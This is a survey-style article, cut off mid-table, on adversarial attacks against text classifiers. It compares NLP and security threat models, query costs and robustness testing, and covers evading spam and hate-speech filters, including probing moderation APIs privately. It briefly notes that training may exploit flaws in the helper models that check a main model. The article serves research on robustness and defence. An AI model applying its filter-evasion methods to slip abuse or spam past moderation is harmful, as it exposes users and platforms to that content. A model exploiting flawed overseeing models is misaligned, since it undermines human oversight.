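# How NLP and security researchers differ in the attacks they study and the attackers they assume

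## Attacks on text models and the parts of a threat model

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to classify, translate, summarise and write human language. Computer security studies how systems fail when someone is trying to make them fail. The two fields overlap when a program classifies text whose writer has a stake in the result, as a spammer does when a filter checks their email. Researchers in both fields publish attacks on such programs, but mostly at different conferences. The main NLP conferences are ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and COLING, and the main security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), CCS and NDSS. General AI conferences such as ICLR and AAAI also publish attacks on text models. An *attack paper* is a publication from any field whose main contribution is a way to make a model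 fail.

### Adversarial examples

Most attack papers on text produce *adversarial examples*: inputs that someone has deliberately made to cause a model to give a wrong output. In the usual set-up the attacker begins with an ordinary input $x$, which the model $f$ correctly labels $y$, and makes a change $\delta$ to it:

$$f(x) = y, \qquad x^* = x + \delta, \qquad f(x^*) \neq y$$

The correct label for $x^*$ must still be $y$. Otherwise, the formula would include edits that turn a positive review into a negative one, and the model should change its answer in those cases. For an image, the plus sign means adding small numbers, listed in $\delta$, to the pixel values, while for a sentence it stands for an edit. An attack is *untargeted* if the attacker accepts any wrong label and *targeted* if the attacker wants a particular one.

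*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a harmless example. A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect". *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation for the group's TextAttack software, calls an edit like this an adversarial *perturbation*. It uses the wider term *adversarial example* to also include text written from scratch to fool a model.

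### The attacker, with a spam filter as the example

A *threat model* states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field from the security side, both use these four headings. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge. Suppose a spammer sells counterfeit watches, and a mail provider runs a filter that labels each message as spam or legitimate.

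The spammer's *goal* is to get the advertisement into inboxes while the mail system otherwise works as before. Biggio and Roli call this an integrity violation. Another attacker might commit an availability violation, making the filter block so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless, or a privacy violation, obtaining private information about the filter or its users. An ordinary spammer like the watch seller wants spam to pass as legitimate and gains nothing when a legitimate message lands in the spam folder.

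*Knowledge* covers the training data, the features the filter measures, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. Attackers almost always know something. Biggio and Roli point out that even in the so-called zero-knowledge setting, the attacker knows what task the classifier performs and has some idea of which changes could affect it. The watch seller, for example, knows at least that spam filters respond to words.

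*Capabilities* are what the attacker can alter, and within what limits. An attacker who can add mislabelled messages to the training data can *poison* the filter, while one who can only write messages can try to *evade* it. The limits depend on the application. Malware must still work after its author disguises it, and by the same logic an advertisement must still tell people what is for sale.

*Strategy* is the method that connects all this to the goal. Biggio and Roli write it as an optimisation problem:

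$$\mathcal{D}^\star \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D})} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}', \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of messages the spammer starts with, $\Phi(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of altered versions the spammer can produce, $\theta$ is what the spammer knows, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the altered messages serve the goal. No attack is best in general, since two researchers who disagree about $\Phi$ or $\mathcal{A}$ can each find the optimal attack and get quite different ones.

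Apruzzese and colleagues find the scheme incomplete because all four headings describe the attacker's relation to a model, which is only one component of a working system. For instance, a mail provider might reject a message because of the sender's address before the classifier processes it.

For attacks on text, the most common way to specify knowledge is by the attacker's access to the model:

- With *white-box access* the spammer has the filter's parameters and can compute its gradients, that is, how the spam score would move if each part of the input changed slightly. The gradients point to the words worth changing.
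- With *score-based access* the spammer sees the filter's confidence in each message, say "spam, 87%", but not the parameters. The spammer can try an edit and keep it if the number falls.
- With *decision-based access* the spammer learns only whether a test message reached the inbox. An edit that takes the filter from 99% to 51% looks the same as an edit that did nothing.

Researchers often group score-based and decision-based access together as "black-box". In *Learning to Attack*, Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) add "blind" attacks, which never query the model and mostly have poor success rates. They thought white-box access was almost impossible to get in real situations, and that the two black-box kinds were more realistic but needed many queries. One recent score-based attack had to query the model more than 2,000 times on average to produce a single adversarial example. This number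 is the attack's *query count*, and for the watch seller it would mean sending 2,000 test emails for one advertisement.

### From spam filters to word substitution

Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who each have costs and gains. The filter in their analysis was naive Bayes, which adds up a number for each feature of a message (the log-odds that a message with this feature is spam) and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Every edit lowers the total by some amount and costs the spammer something. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of edits that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if

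$$W(x, x') < \Delta U_A$$

where $W(x, x')$ is the cost of turning message $x$ into $x'$ and $\Delta U_A$ is what the spammer gains when the message gets through. Cost has a commercial meaning here, since no sensible spammer will alter a message until it stops selling the product. Whether the new message resembles the old one is of no interest in itself. On knowledge, though, Dalvi and colleagues were generous: their adversary knows every parameter of the filter, an assumption they admitted was unlikely to hold in practice. Security research thus began with a believable motive and a rather unbelievable amount of information.

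Image researchers began studying such attacks about a decade later. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Biggio's group found a similar gradient-based attack in parallel. According to Biggio and Roli, Biggio's group was trying to evade spam and malware detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what features a network had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would flip the label. They expected it to alter the background or the shape of the object, but almost nothing visible changed.

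These starting points led to two different mathematical problems, where $d$ measures the distance between the original and the altered input:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \;\; \text{such that} \;\; f(x') \neq f(x)$$

$$\max_{x'} \; \text{confidence in the wrong label} \;\; \text{such that} \;\; d(x, x') \leq d_{\max}$$

The first measures how sensitive a model is, while the second measures how much damage an attacker can do with a given freedom to edit, all of which the attacker will normally use. According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception in the area is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Their objection had little effect on the usual definition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already described adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as the result of small, intentionally worst-case perturbations, which they computed quickly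 by shifting every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the model's error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with essentially the same definition.

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) brought these attacks to text. Its target was a classifier of film reviews that represented each word as 128 numbers. Gradients give a direction in which to change those numbers, but a small step in that direction generally doesn't land on a word. The researchers therefore searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one that best matched the direction. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71 words, made the classifier wrong on all 2,000 reviews in its training set. The algorithm did not require a new word to mean the same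 as the old one. The researchers worked at Pennsylvania State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, and they used the film reviews as a stand-in for intelligence reports.

So security researchers made the first adaptation to words, or at least a very early one. But in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) credit a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who attacked question-answering systems, as the first on text. Zhang and colleagues chose the papers for their survey from NLP and AI conferences and from preprints, and listed no security conference among their sources. They use the term "threat model" differently, to cover the attacker's knowledge of the model, the kind of wrong output, the unit of text that changes (character, word or sentence) and the motivation. For an attack, the motivation is to examine the network's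 robustness, meaning how well it keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change. They don't include what a spammer can afford or stands to gain.

### What "imperceptible" means for a sentence

Research on text attacks adopted the *imperceptibility constraint* along with the image problem. It requires a changed text to look or read almost like the original. The constraint is easy to state for images and sound. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the usual measures as the largest change to any pixel for an image and the distortion in decibels for a recording. Both are simple to compute and agree fairly well with what people notice.

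Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A pixel can become slightly redder, but "perfect" cannot become slightly "spotless". A reader who compares the two versions of a text can see any change of word, and a small change can reverse the meaning. Zhang and colleagues note that deleting a negation changes the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering single pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists some exceptions, which use invisible characters or identical-looking letters from other alphabets. Morris found no agreement in the field on what imperceptibility means for language.

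Researchers settled on two substitutes. *Visual similarity* means that the new text looks like the old one, perhaps with a few typing errors. Researchers often measure it by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two strings. *Semantic similarity* means that the new text has the same meaning, as a paraphrase does. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), earlier work used only visual constraints and later work turned to measures of meaning. One reason to look beyond typing errors is that a spellchecker can undo many of them.

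Measuring meaning is an unsolved problem in NLP, so attackers usually use a second model to give the pair of texts a similarity score $S(x, x^*)$. The attack accepts the edit if the score is at least some threshold $\epsilon$. But the second model can also be wrong. In one of Morris's examples, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", and the similarity score was 0.93, high enough to pass. The model under attack correctly changed its answer because the sentence now meant something else, but standard methods would have recorded the change as an error.

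To see how common such cases are, Morris attacked the similarity models directly by swapping words for their antonyms. Across three datasets, with three classifiers for each, genuine adversarial examples were over twice as common as cases where the similarity model was at fault. The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. Roth and colleagues explain that looser constraints raise the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack changes the output as intended, so the rates of two attacks with different constraints are not comparable.

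### TextAttack and the assembly of attacks

By 2020 there were many attacks on text, each with its own code, so Morris and colleagues built TextAttack to bring them into one system. TextAttack treats an attack as a search through possible edits and splits it into four components. The table shows these components for two well-known attacks: DeepWordBug, which introduces typing errors, and TextFooler, which produced the "spotless" example.

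| Component | What it settles | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | When the attack has succeeded | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | Which edits are acceptable | A limit on edit distance | Similar word and sentence meaning, same part of speech |
| Transformation | Which edits to try | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Replace a word with a near-synonym |
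| Search method | In what order to try them | Most influential words first | Most influential words first |

TextAttack's documentation includes a sample run of DeepWordBug on 200 film reviews. The classifier had labelled 157 of them correctly before any attack, and the software attacked only those. It succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%, with an average of about 33 queries for each successful perturbation.

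The first release contained 16 published attacks, many of which shared components. Eight used the search in the table, which ranks words by their influence on the output and works through them in that order. Six drew their replacement words from the same kind of synonym-adjusted word vectors. Morris and colleagues observed that new attacks often reuse existing components and add one or two new ones, and they designed the software to make this easy. To use TextFooler against a translation system, for example, a researcher would need to write only a new goal function. Roth and colleagues later described each attack in their survey as "simply a distinct configuration of four components". A second toolkit, OpenAttack, followed in 2021 with a partly different set of methods, and *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a research competition entry that combined attacks from both toolkits.

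This helped researchers compare methods. It also made a new attack paper easier to produce, because a researcher could turn a new search method or source of synonyms into a working attack without deciding who the attacker was. The four components only partly match the four parts of a threat model. The search method corresponds to strategy, and the transformation and constraints correspond to capabilities. Knowledge has no component of its own; it follows from whether the attack uses gradients or only outputs. The goal function checks the model's output but not what anyone would gain from the error. Thirteen of the 16 attacks accept any wrong label, and the software attacks every input that the model classifies correctly. On a set of emails, it would therefore also try to make legitimate messages look like spam, unless the researcher removed them first.

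That hardly matters for the purpose Morris and colleagues gave, which was to improve the performance and robustness of models, because an honest message that a filter wrongly blocks is still a fault worth finding. But it matters a good deal if the same experiment is supposed to show what a spammer could do. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) complained that most work on adversarial text does not distinguish the security purpose from evaluating models, explaining them, or creating extra training data.

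## The view that NLP attack papers claim a security purpose they do not serve

Chen and colleagues published their complaint at EMNLP, an NLP conference, and three of the seven authors had co-written one of the word-substitution attacks they criticised. They still thought such attacks useful, but objected that researchers justified them by pointing to malicious users and then designed experiments that had little to do with such users. They argued that NLP researchers stress novel methods while security researchers start from actual security scenarios, and they asked researchers to state in future papers which goal they pursue.

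### Four roles for adversarial examples

The argument starts from four things that people do with adversarial examples:

- *Security*: revealing practical problems in models that someone has a reason to fool.
- *Evaluation*: measuring robustness to inputs unlike the training data, such as the varied ways in which ordinary users write.
- *Explainability*: finding out part of how a model reaches its decisions.
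- *Data augmentation*: adding the examples to the training data to make a model more accurate or more robust.

An example that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another. Chen and colleagues want clean text with small changes for data augmentation, but for security they care whether the attacker's message survives and how much effort the attack takes. They say papers that mix these purposes typically claim to reveal security problems but test on tasks such as sentiment analysis. It is hard to identify an attacker who would benefit from making a program misread a favourable film review as unfavourable.

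NLP attack papers continued to claim a security purpose after this criticism. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, open by calling adversarial attacks a real-world security threat. Their example is an attack on Google Translate that produced vulgar outputs and dropped sentences, but their paper is about classifiers. They define the adversary's task in the usual way, without mentioning what the adversary gains.

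### What someone evading a hate-speech filter has and wants

Suppose a person wants to post abuse on a social media site that checks every comment automatically. Chen and colleagues find four faults in security-motivated papers, each a way the attackers in those papers differ from this person.

Most attacks rely on the model's gradients or confidence scores. A person posting abuse has neither, because the site only publishes or rejects the comment. Chen and colleagues therefore want security research to assume decision-based access, in which the attacker sees only the model's decision.

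The imperceptibility constraint doesn't fit either. The poster wants to get past the filter and convey the abuse, and can change the rest of the comment as much as necessary. Readers never see an earlier version to compare it with. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a crude sentence about a toaster. A published synonym-based attack turned "toaster" into "wassailer" and "place" into "topographic", and softened the swearing. Their imitation of a real user's attack keeps all the original words, but makes one visible change to the swearword and adds some irrelevant text at the end. The tampering is obvious, but the sentence is still offensive, whereas the synonym version is close to nonsense.

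Zhang and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019. They argued that people and grammar checkers easily notice invalid words and broken syntax, so a practical attack needs edits that are imperceptible and grammatical. They accepted visibly broken text only for making a model more robust. The disagreement is about who or what checks the text before it reaches its audience. A visible edit puts the attack at risk if a moderator reads each comment or a spellchecker runs before the classifier, but it matters very little to the poster if the classifier is the only obstacle. The field has not settled the matter. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* still called imperceptibility necessary in 2023, while *VertAttack* (2024) pointed out that many attacks do not require it.

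Then there is the number of queries. Word-substitution and paraphrasing attacks often need hundreds per example, and on a live site every query is a comment that the person has to submit. Even the query count understates the problem, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. A comment that passes has no further consequences, but a rejected one may lead the site to slow down or suspend the account. They write the attacker's cost as

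$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}, \qquad c_{\text{flagged}} \gg c_0$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the system flags as bad, and the two $c$ terms are the costs per query. Their measurements come from image classifiers. About half or more of the queries drew a flag in every attack they measured, and the most economical attack needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 drew a flag. If text attacks behave similarly, our poster would collect a couple of hundred rejections before getting one comment through. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks and cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by making vastly more harmless queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) considers even a few hundred flagged queries plenty to alert the defenders.

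Some texts need far fewer attempts. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) assumes an attacker much like the one Chen and colleagues describe, a writer whose posts a platform has rejected and who has a motive and an opportunity to experiment. In one of the paper's examples, an attack tried 26 versions of a political sentence before one got past a propaganda classifier. The successful edit replaced "Despite" with "Given".

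Finally, many attacks assume an expert attacker, because they rely on a database of word meanings or on a second language model that proposes replacements. People who post hate speech often know nothing about NLP and try simple tricks instead. Chen and colleagues publish little direct evidence for this, only five Chinese social media posts, three with altered characters and two with irrelevant words added. They also drew on the experience of practitioners and on security research about images in illicit advertising. But they ask only that researchers pay some attention to simple methods as well as professional ones.

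Largely the same group later sorted edits by who would make them. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) attributed synonym swaps mainly to benign users, distracting additions to attackers, and typing errors to both. On this view, a synonym attack can still be a sensible experiment, but it provides evidence about ordinary writers.

### The reordered aims

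The four faults lead Chen and colleagues to a new ranking of what a security-motivated attack should achieve:

| Aim | How they measure it | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the detector | Attack success rate | First |
| Preserve the adversarial meaning | Validity, as human judges rate it | First |
| Save computation and queries | Query count | First |
| Make small changes | Edit distance | Second |
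| Write good text | Perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) and grammar errors | Second |

*Validity* replaces the similarity score of earlier attacks, and the two differ in what they compare. The usual requirement and the new one look like this:

$$\text{usual:} \quad f(x^*) \neq y \;\text{ and }\; S(x, x^*) \geq \epsilon$$

$$\text{security:} \quad f(x^*) \neq y \;\text{ and }\; V(x^*, m) = 1, \;\text{ with few queries}$$

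$S$ measures how close the new text is to the old one. $V$ is 1 if the new text still conveys the attacker's message $m$, however little of the old text remains. (Chen and colleagues describe validity in words, which this notation paraphrases.) The message is the abuse in a toxic comment, the illegal or time-wasting offer in spam, and the sensitive information in a leak. Padding the toaster sentence with irrelevant words lowers $S$ but leaves $V$ at 1, because the sentence is still just as abusive.

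Later attack papers have moved towards some of these aims. *LimeAttack* (2023) assumes decision-based access with a budget of 100 queries, which it describes as matching real-world settings. *HQA-Attack* (2024) tests decision-based attacks on commercial services from Google and Alibaba, with a limit of 350 queries. *LBA* (2026) also studies low query budgets and compares its attack with four other decision-based attacks.

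The rest of the old design remains, however. *LimeAttack* reports results on film reviews, news topics and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), and *HQA-Attack* used film reviews when it tested its attack on the commercial services. In *LBA*, the text-quality part of the objective weights similarity at 0.75 and fluency at 0.25, although Chen and colleagues had made both secondary. A person who submits 100 versions of an abusive comment is also still likely to attract attention.

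*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) follows the proposal more closely. Its attacker has an ordinary account on a social media site or forum, cannot see inside the moderation system, and succeeds only if human readers still recognise the content as harmful.

### When fluent text matters

One objection to putting text quality second is that some attackers need good text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news will get more of the response the attacker wants if they read naturally. They reply that quality still matters and gives way only when it conflicts with the attack's success, so an attacker who can make a message both fluent and successful should do so.

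Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, make the opposing case. Fake news, spam, phishing and hate speech are meant for human readers, so an effective attack must produce text that is both valid and *natural*, meaning that readers believe a person wrote it. For example, a phishing email in awkward English may pass the filter but fail to deceive its recipients.

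Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine word-substitution attacks on 378 adults, who read film and service reviews and said whether each was positive or negative. Participants chose the dataset's label for 89% of the original reviews but only 72% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks, they chose it 55% of the time, not much better than guessing. They also identified 60% of the altered texts as computer-altered. The researchers concluded that existing attacks are impractical where people are involved.

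The result on labels supports Chen and colleagues, who also say word substitution often destroys the message. The result on naturalness is hard to use against them, because the questionnaire first explained what computer-altered text was and asked people to look for it, which people don't do when scrolling through comments. The study measured suspicion but not whether suspicion made a text less effective, which would have been hard to measure with reviews. It also left out character-level edits, on the grounds that people detect them easily and spelling checks can reverse them. Chen and colleagues think real attackers use those edits most.

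Still, the reply about conflicting aims doesn't quite work for spam. A spammer's sales are roughly

$$\text{sales} = n \times p \times r$$

where $n$ is the number of messages sent, $p$ the share that pass the filter and $r$ the share of delivered messages that lead to a purchase. Take some invented numbers. Of 100,000 clumsy messages, 10% get through and one recipient in 10,000 buys, which makes one sale. Of 100,000 fluent messages only 5% get through, but one recipient in 2,500 buys, which makes two. The aims conflict here, and the spammer should choose fluency, although the ranking puts fooling the detector first. The older analysis by Dalvi and colleagues handles this case better because it asks what the spammer gains overall.

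The ranking is much more plausible for hate speech, since an insult doesn't need to look professionally written to hurt someone. Chen and colleagues define validity separately for each task but use the same ranking of priorities for all of them. Letting the ranking vary by task would fit their argument better.

### Whether score-based access fits any role

In their most far-reaching claim, Chen and colleagues suggest that score-based attacks may have limited research significance for any purpose. A real attacker sees only the model's decisions, so for security research, score-based attacks assume too much access. For other purposes, the researcher wants to improve a model at hand and should have its parameters, so limiting access to scores is needlessly restrictive. If both arguments are right, a large share of the literature studies a situation that hardly anyone is in.

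The claim about attackers has exceptions, because some moderation services return scores. The best-known is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It rates the toxicity of a comment between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It was free, although users had to apply for access. OpenAI's moderation service, which was free but rate-limited, also returned a score for each category of harm when *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) tested it.

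Someone with an account at such a service could test versions of a comment privately and post only the final one. This would remove most of the penalty that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, because the failed attempts would never reach the site where the comment will appear.

But the attacker would need to know which service the site uses and how it uses it. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents a Perspective plugin that lets a forum's operator choose the score at which the software acts. The plugin asks anyone whose comment scores above that threshold whether they really want to post it, so commenters learn which side of the threshold they are on but not the score. *VertAttack* acknowledges that websites rarely share their exact classifier. Its experiments therefore include cases where the attacker gets scores from one classifier and has to fool another, whereas earlier work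 had assumed that the two were the same.

Perspective will soon stop being an example of score-based access. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day, and new users could apply only until February. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* assumes the attacker gets scores only "when available", which seems about right. Score-based access can describe a real attacker, but a paper that assumes it for security reasons should state where the scores come from.

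The other half of the claim, that anyone testing a model for other reasons should have its parameters, has held up less well, partly because its proponents softened it. In 2022 they noted that some researchers deliberately test only a model's behaviour even when they could look inside. A year later, in work on evaluation, Chen and colleagues accepted that score-based access was reasonable for very large models, where gradients take a lot of computation, though they still thought that practitioners mostly have full access. But in their pilot experiments, gradients were no better than scores for ranking the words in a text by importance, so they left gradients out of the main experiments. This removes one reason to think that an evaluator with only scores is badly equipped, although gradients may still be useful for other kinds of attack.

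Many evaluators also don't own the model. A newspaper that relies on an outside moderation service has good reason to test it but can't obtain its parameters. Academic researchers have been in the same position. Hartmann and colleagues found 83 papers on toxicity and hate speech that evaluated Perspective, and Jigsaw gave outside users scores but kept the model proprietary.

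## The view that attacks on text are tests of robustness

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model can attack it without assuming a malicious attacker. The attack is then like a trick question a teacher sets to check whether pupils have understood a text. Chen and colleagues accept this use, which they call evaluation, and several choices they criticised in security papers make sense for this purpose.

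### A distracting sentence as a reading test

Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), which Zhang and colleagues credit as the first attack on text, was a test of this kind. It examined programs that read a Wikipedia paragraph and answer a question by copying a phrase from it. The best program scored 84.7 on F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, while people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that the programs had mostly learned to look for words that also appear in the question.

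Their method adds one misleading sentence to the paragraph. It swaps words in the question until the question is about something else, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then makes up an answer of the right type and combines the altered question and the made-up answer into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any statement that contradicts the true answer. In one case the question was which quarterback had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program switched its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

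Across 16 published programs, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four programs Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but partly because the method tries several sentences and keeps the one with the worst result, so it also captures ordinary human mistakes. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people's scores fell by only 3.4 points, while the programs' average still fell to about 47.

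Jia and Liang's results are good evidence that the programs understand text poorly, whether or not anyone would want to make them give wrong answers. The paper mentions spam detection only as a task where resisting attacks may be a goal in itself.

### Three motives and the experiments they justify

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give three common reasons for measuring how well models withstand attacks:

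- to defend a system against people who gain when it misbehaves;
- to find out how badly a model can do in the worst case;
- to measure progress towards human abilities, since small changes can reduce a model that normally beats people to random guessing.

Jia and Liang's experiment belongs under the last of these. The worst-case motive is easiest to see with a system that fails once in a billion cases. Even after a million random trials, the chance of having seen a failure is only

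$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. An adversary looks for the failure directly. What the tester wants to know is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\, d(x,x') \leq d_{\max}} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

where $L$ measures the model's error. In words, take each input with its correct answer, find the permitted change that does the most harm, and average the harm. Nobody can try every permitted change to a long text, so a real attack finds only some of the failures, and a weak attack makes a fragile model look sturdy. This is the case for white-box access. The tester should use whatever helps the search, and it doesn't matter whether a spammer could get hold of the gradients.

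Robustness testers use meaning-preserving edits because the correct answer normally stays the same when the meaning does. They can then reuse the old answers for thousands of altered texts without paying people to label them again. Security papers instead justify these edits as a way to hide the attack, which a tester doesn't need to do. Ordinary tasks like sentiment analysis suit this kind of testing because any adult can check whether an edited film review is still favourable.

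Carlini and colleagues want even researchers with no interest in security to specify a threat model. A claim that a model is robust can be tested only if researchers state which changes the model should withstand.

Testers also learn more from a worst-case test when it finds no failure than when it finds one. If a strong search finds no failure, ordinary accidents probably won't cause one either. But attacks on text usually do find a failure, and the tester still doesn't know how often, if ever, users will run into it.

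### Problems that threaten nobody yet

A related argument is that an attack can be an unsolved research problem without being a real-world threat. Researchers often study a simplified problem because it is easier to see what is going wrong. They know the simplifying assumptions are false, but hope that what they learn will be useful in more complicated settings. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave the example of making a classifier mistake a picture of a cat for guacamole. Nobody is going to do this for gain, but Carlini thinks it points to something fundamental about machine learning models.

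*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that most schemes for making advanced AI behave as intended rely on helper models to train or check a main model. If the main model does better when the helper wrongly approves its output, training may exploit the helper's mistakes even without a human attacker.

*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a more sceptical commentary, suggests that small-change attacks are popular because they can be defined in a short equation, require no knowledge of the application, and are fun to read about. It also reports that the best solutions to the small-change problem don't seem to carry over to other threat models. This is a serious objection, because the case for studying a simplified problem depends on its lessons carrying over. Most of this debate concerns images, though, and Jia and Liang's test showed something about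 reading-comprehension programs whether or not it helped anyone build a better one.

The argument doesn't justify calling a research problem a threat. Some researchers may think of their attacks as puzzles and mention malicious users only because they think reviewers expect it. This is a guess, but it would explain much of what Chen and colleagues complained about.

### Whether the altered texts are fair tests

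A robustness test can reuse the original labels only if they are still correct for the altered texts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked this for two leading synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one film review, an attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which seems reasonable for the altered review.

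The researchers showed people the original and altered texts together and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 38% of the altered texts had more errors than the originals.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It accepted only closer synonyms and sentences more similar to the original, using thresholds they chose from human ratings, and it rejected any edit that the grammar checker flagged. Ratings of how well the edits preserved meaning rose to about 4. Across five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Requiring closer synonyms caused most of the drop, and the grammar check caused hardly any of it.

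The new figures may overstate the models' robustness, because a strict threshold also rejects some good synonyms and the attack tried only word swaps, not other kinds of paraphrase. But most of the original success rate depended on lenient constraints. A published comparison between the two attacks also depended on them. TextFooler had reported the higher success rate, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, though it used over 40 times as many queries.

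*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also found the usual automatic checks highly insufficient. One cause it identifies is that attacks use dictionary synonyms for every sense of a word, not just the sense used in the sentence.

The human study by Dyrmishi and colleagues tested more attacks, with far more participants. The papers that introduced its nine attacks each had six human judges or fewer, and two had none. Participants judged over 3,000 texts of at most 50 words. Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five untouched ones, and later compared some altered texts with their originals.

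The attacks lowered agreement with the dataset's labels by about 17 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely between attacks. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, participants agreed with the label between 84% and 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from their agreement on unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, agreement was close to chance. Suppose an attack like those two changes a model's answer on 90 of 100 reviews. If readers accept the original label for 55% of the altered versions, only about 50 of the 90 changes are clear mistakes.

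The study's results on naturalness matter less here, because a clumsy sentence is still a fair test if the right answer is clear, unless the researcher presents it as a sample of how ordinary people write. TextFooler's results in the two studies show that a review can remain favourable or unfavourable after its meaning has changed quite a lot. Whether such an edit is valid depends on whether the tester wants to preserve the label or the meaning.

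### RobTest

In 2023, a year after criticizing attack papers, Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy. They complained that researchers usually picked a single attack by intuition and reported a score from which practitioners could learn very little about the model. Their toolkit, RobTest, applies eight kinds of change: typing errors, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, words suggested by a language model, altered word endings, rearranged syntax and added distractions. The changes don't have to be imperceptible. A review that praises a film for taking "chancs" is a fair test because real users write like that.

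RobTest reports two scores for each kind of change. The *worst* score is the share of texts that the model gets right in every altered version, and the *average* score is the share of altered versions that it gets right. Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a widely used language model, on film reviews, with at least 100 variants of each. When 5% of the characters had random typing errors, the average score was 90.1 and the worst score was 35.5. A user who makes a few mistakes will usually get the right result, but someone who keeps trying will usually find a version that fails. An attack success rate alone therefore doesn't measure how well the model works for ordinary users.

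Validity is the harder problem. Three annotators reviewed successful adversarial examples and accepted only those that kept both the label and the meaning that supported it. The table shows the percentage they accepted at each amount of change, counted in characters for the first two rows and in words for the others.

| Kind of change | 5% changed | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 |
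| Look-alike characters | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 |
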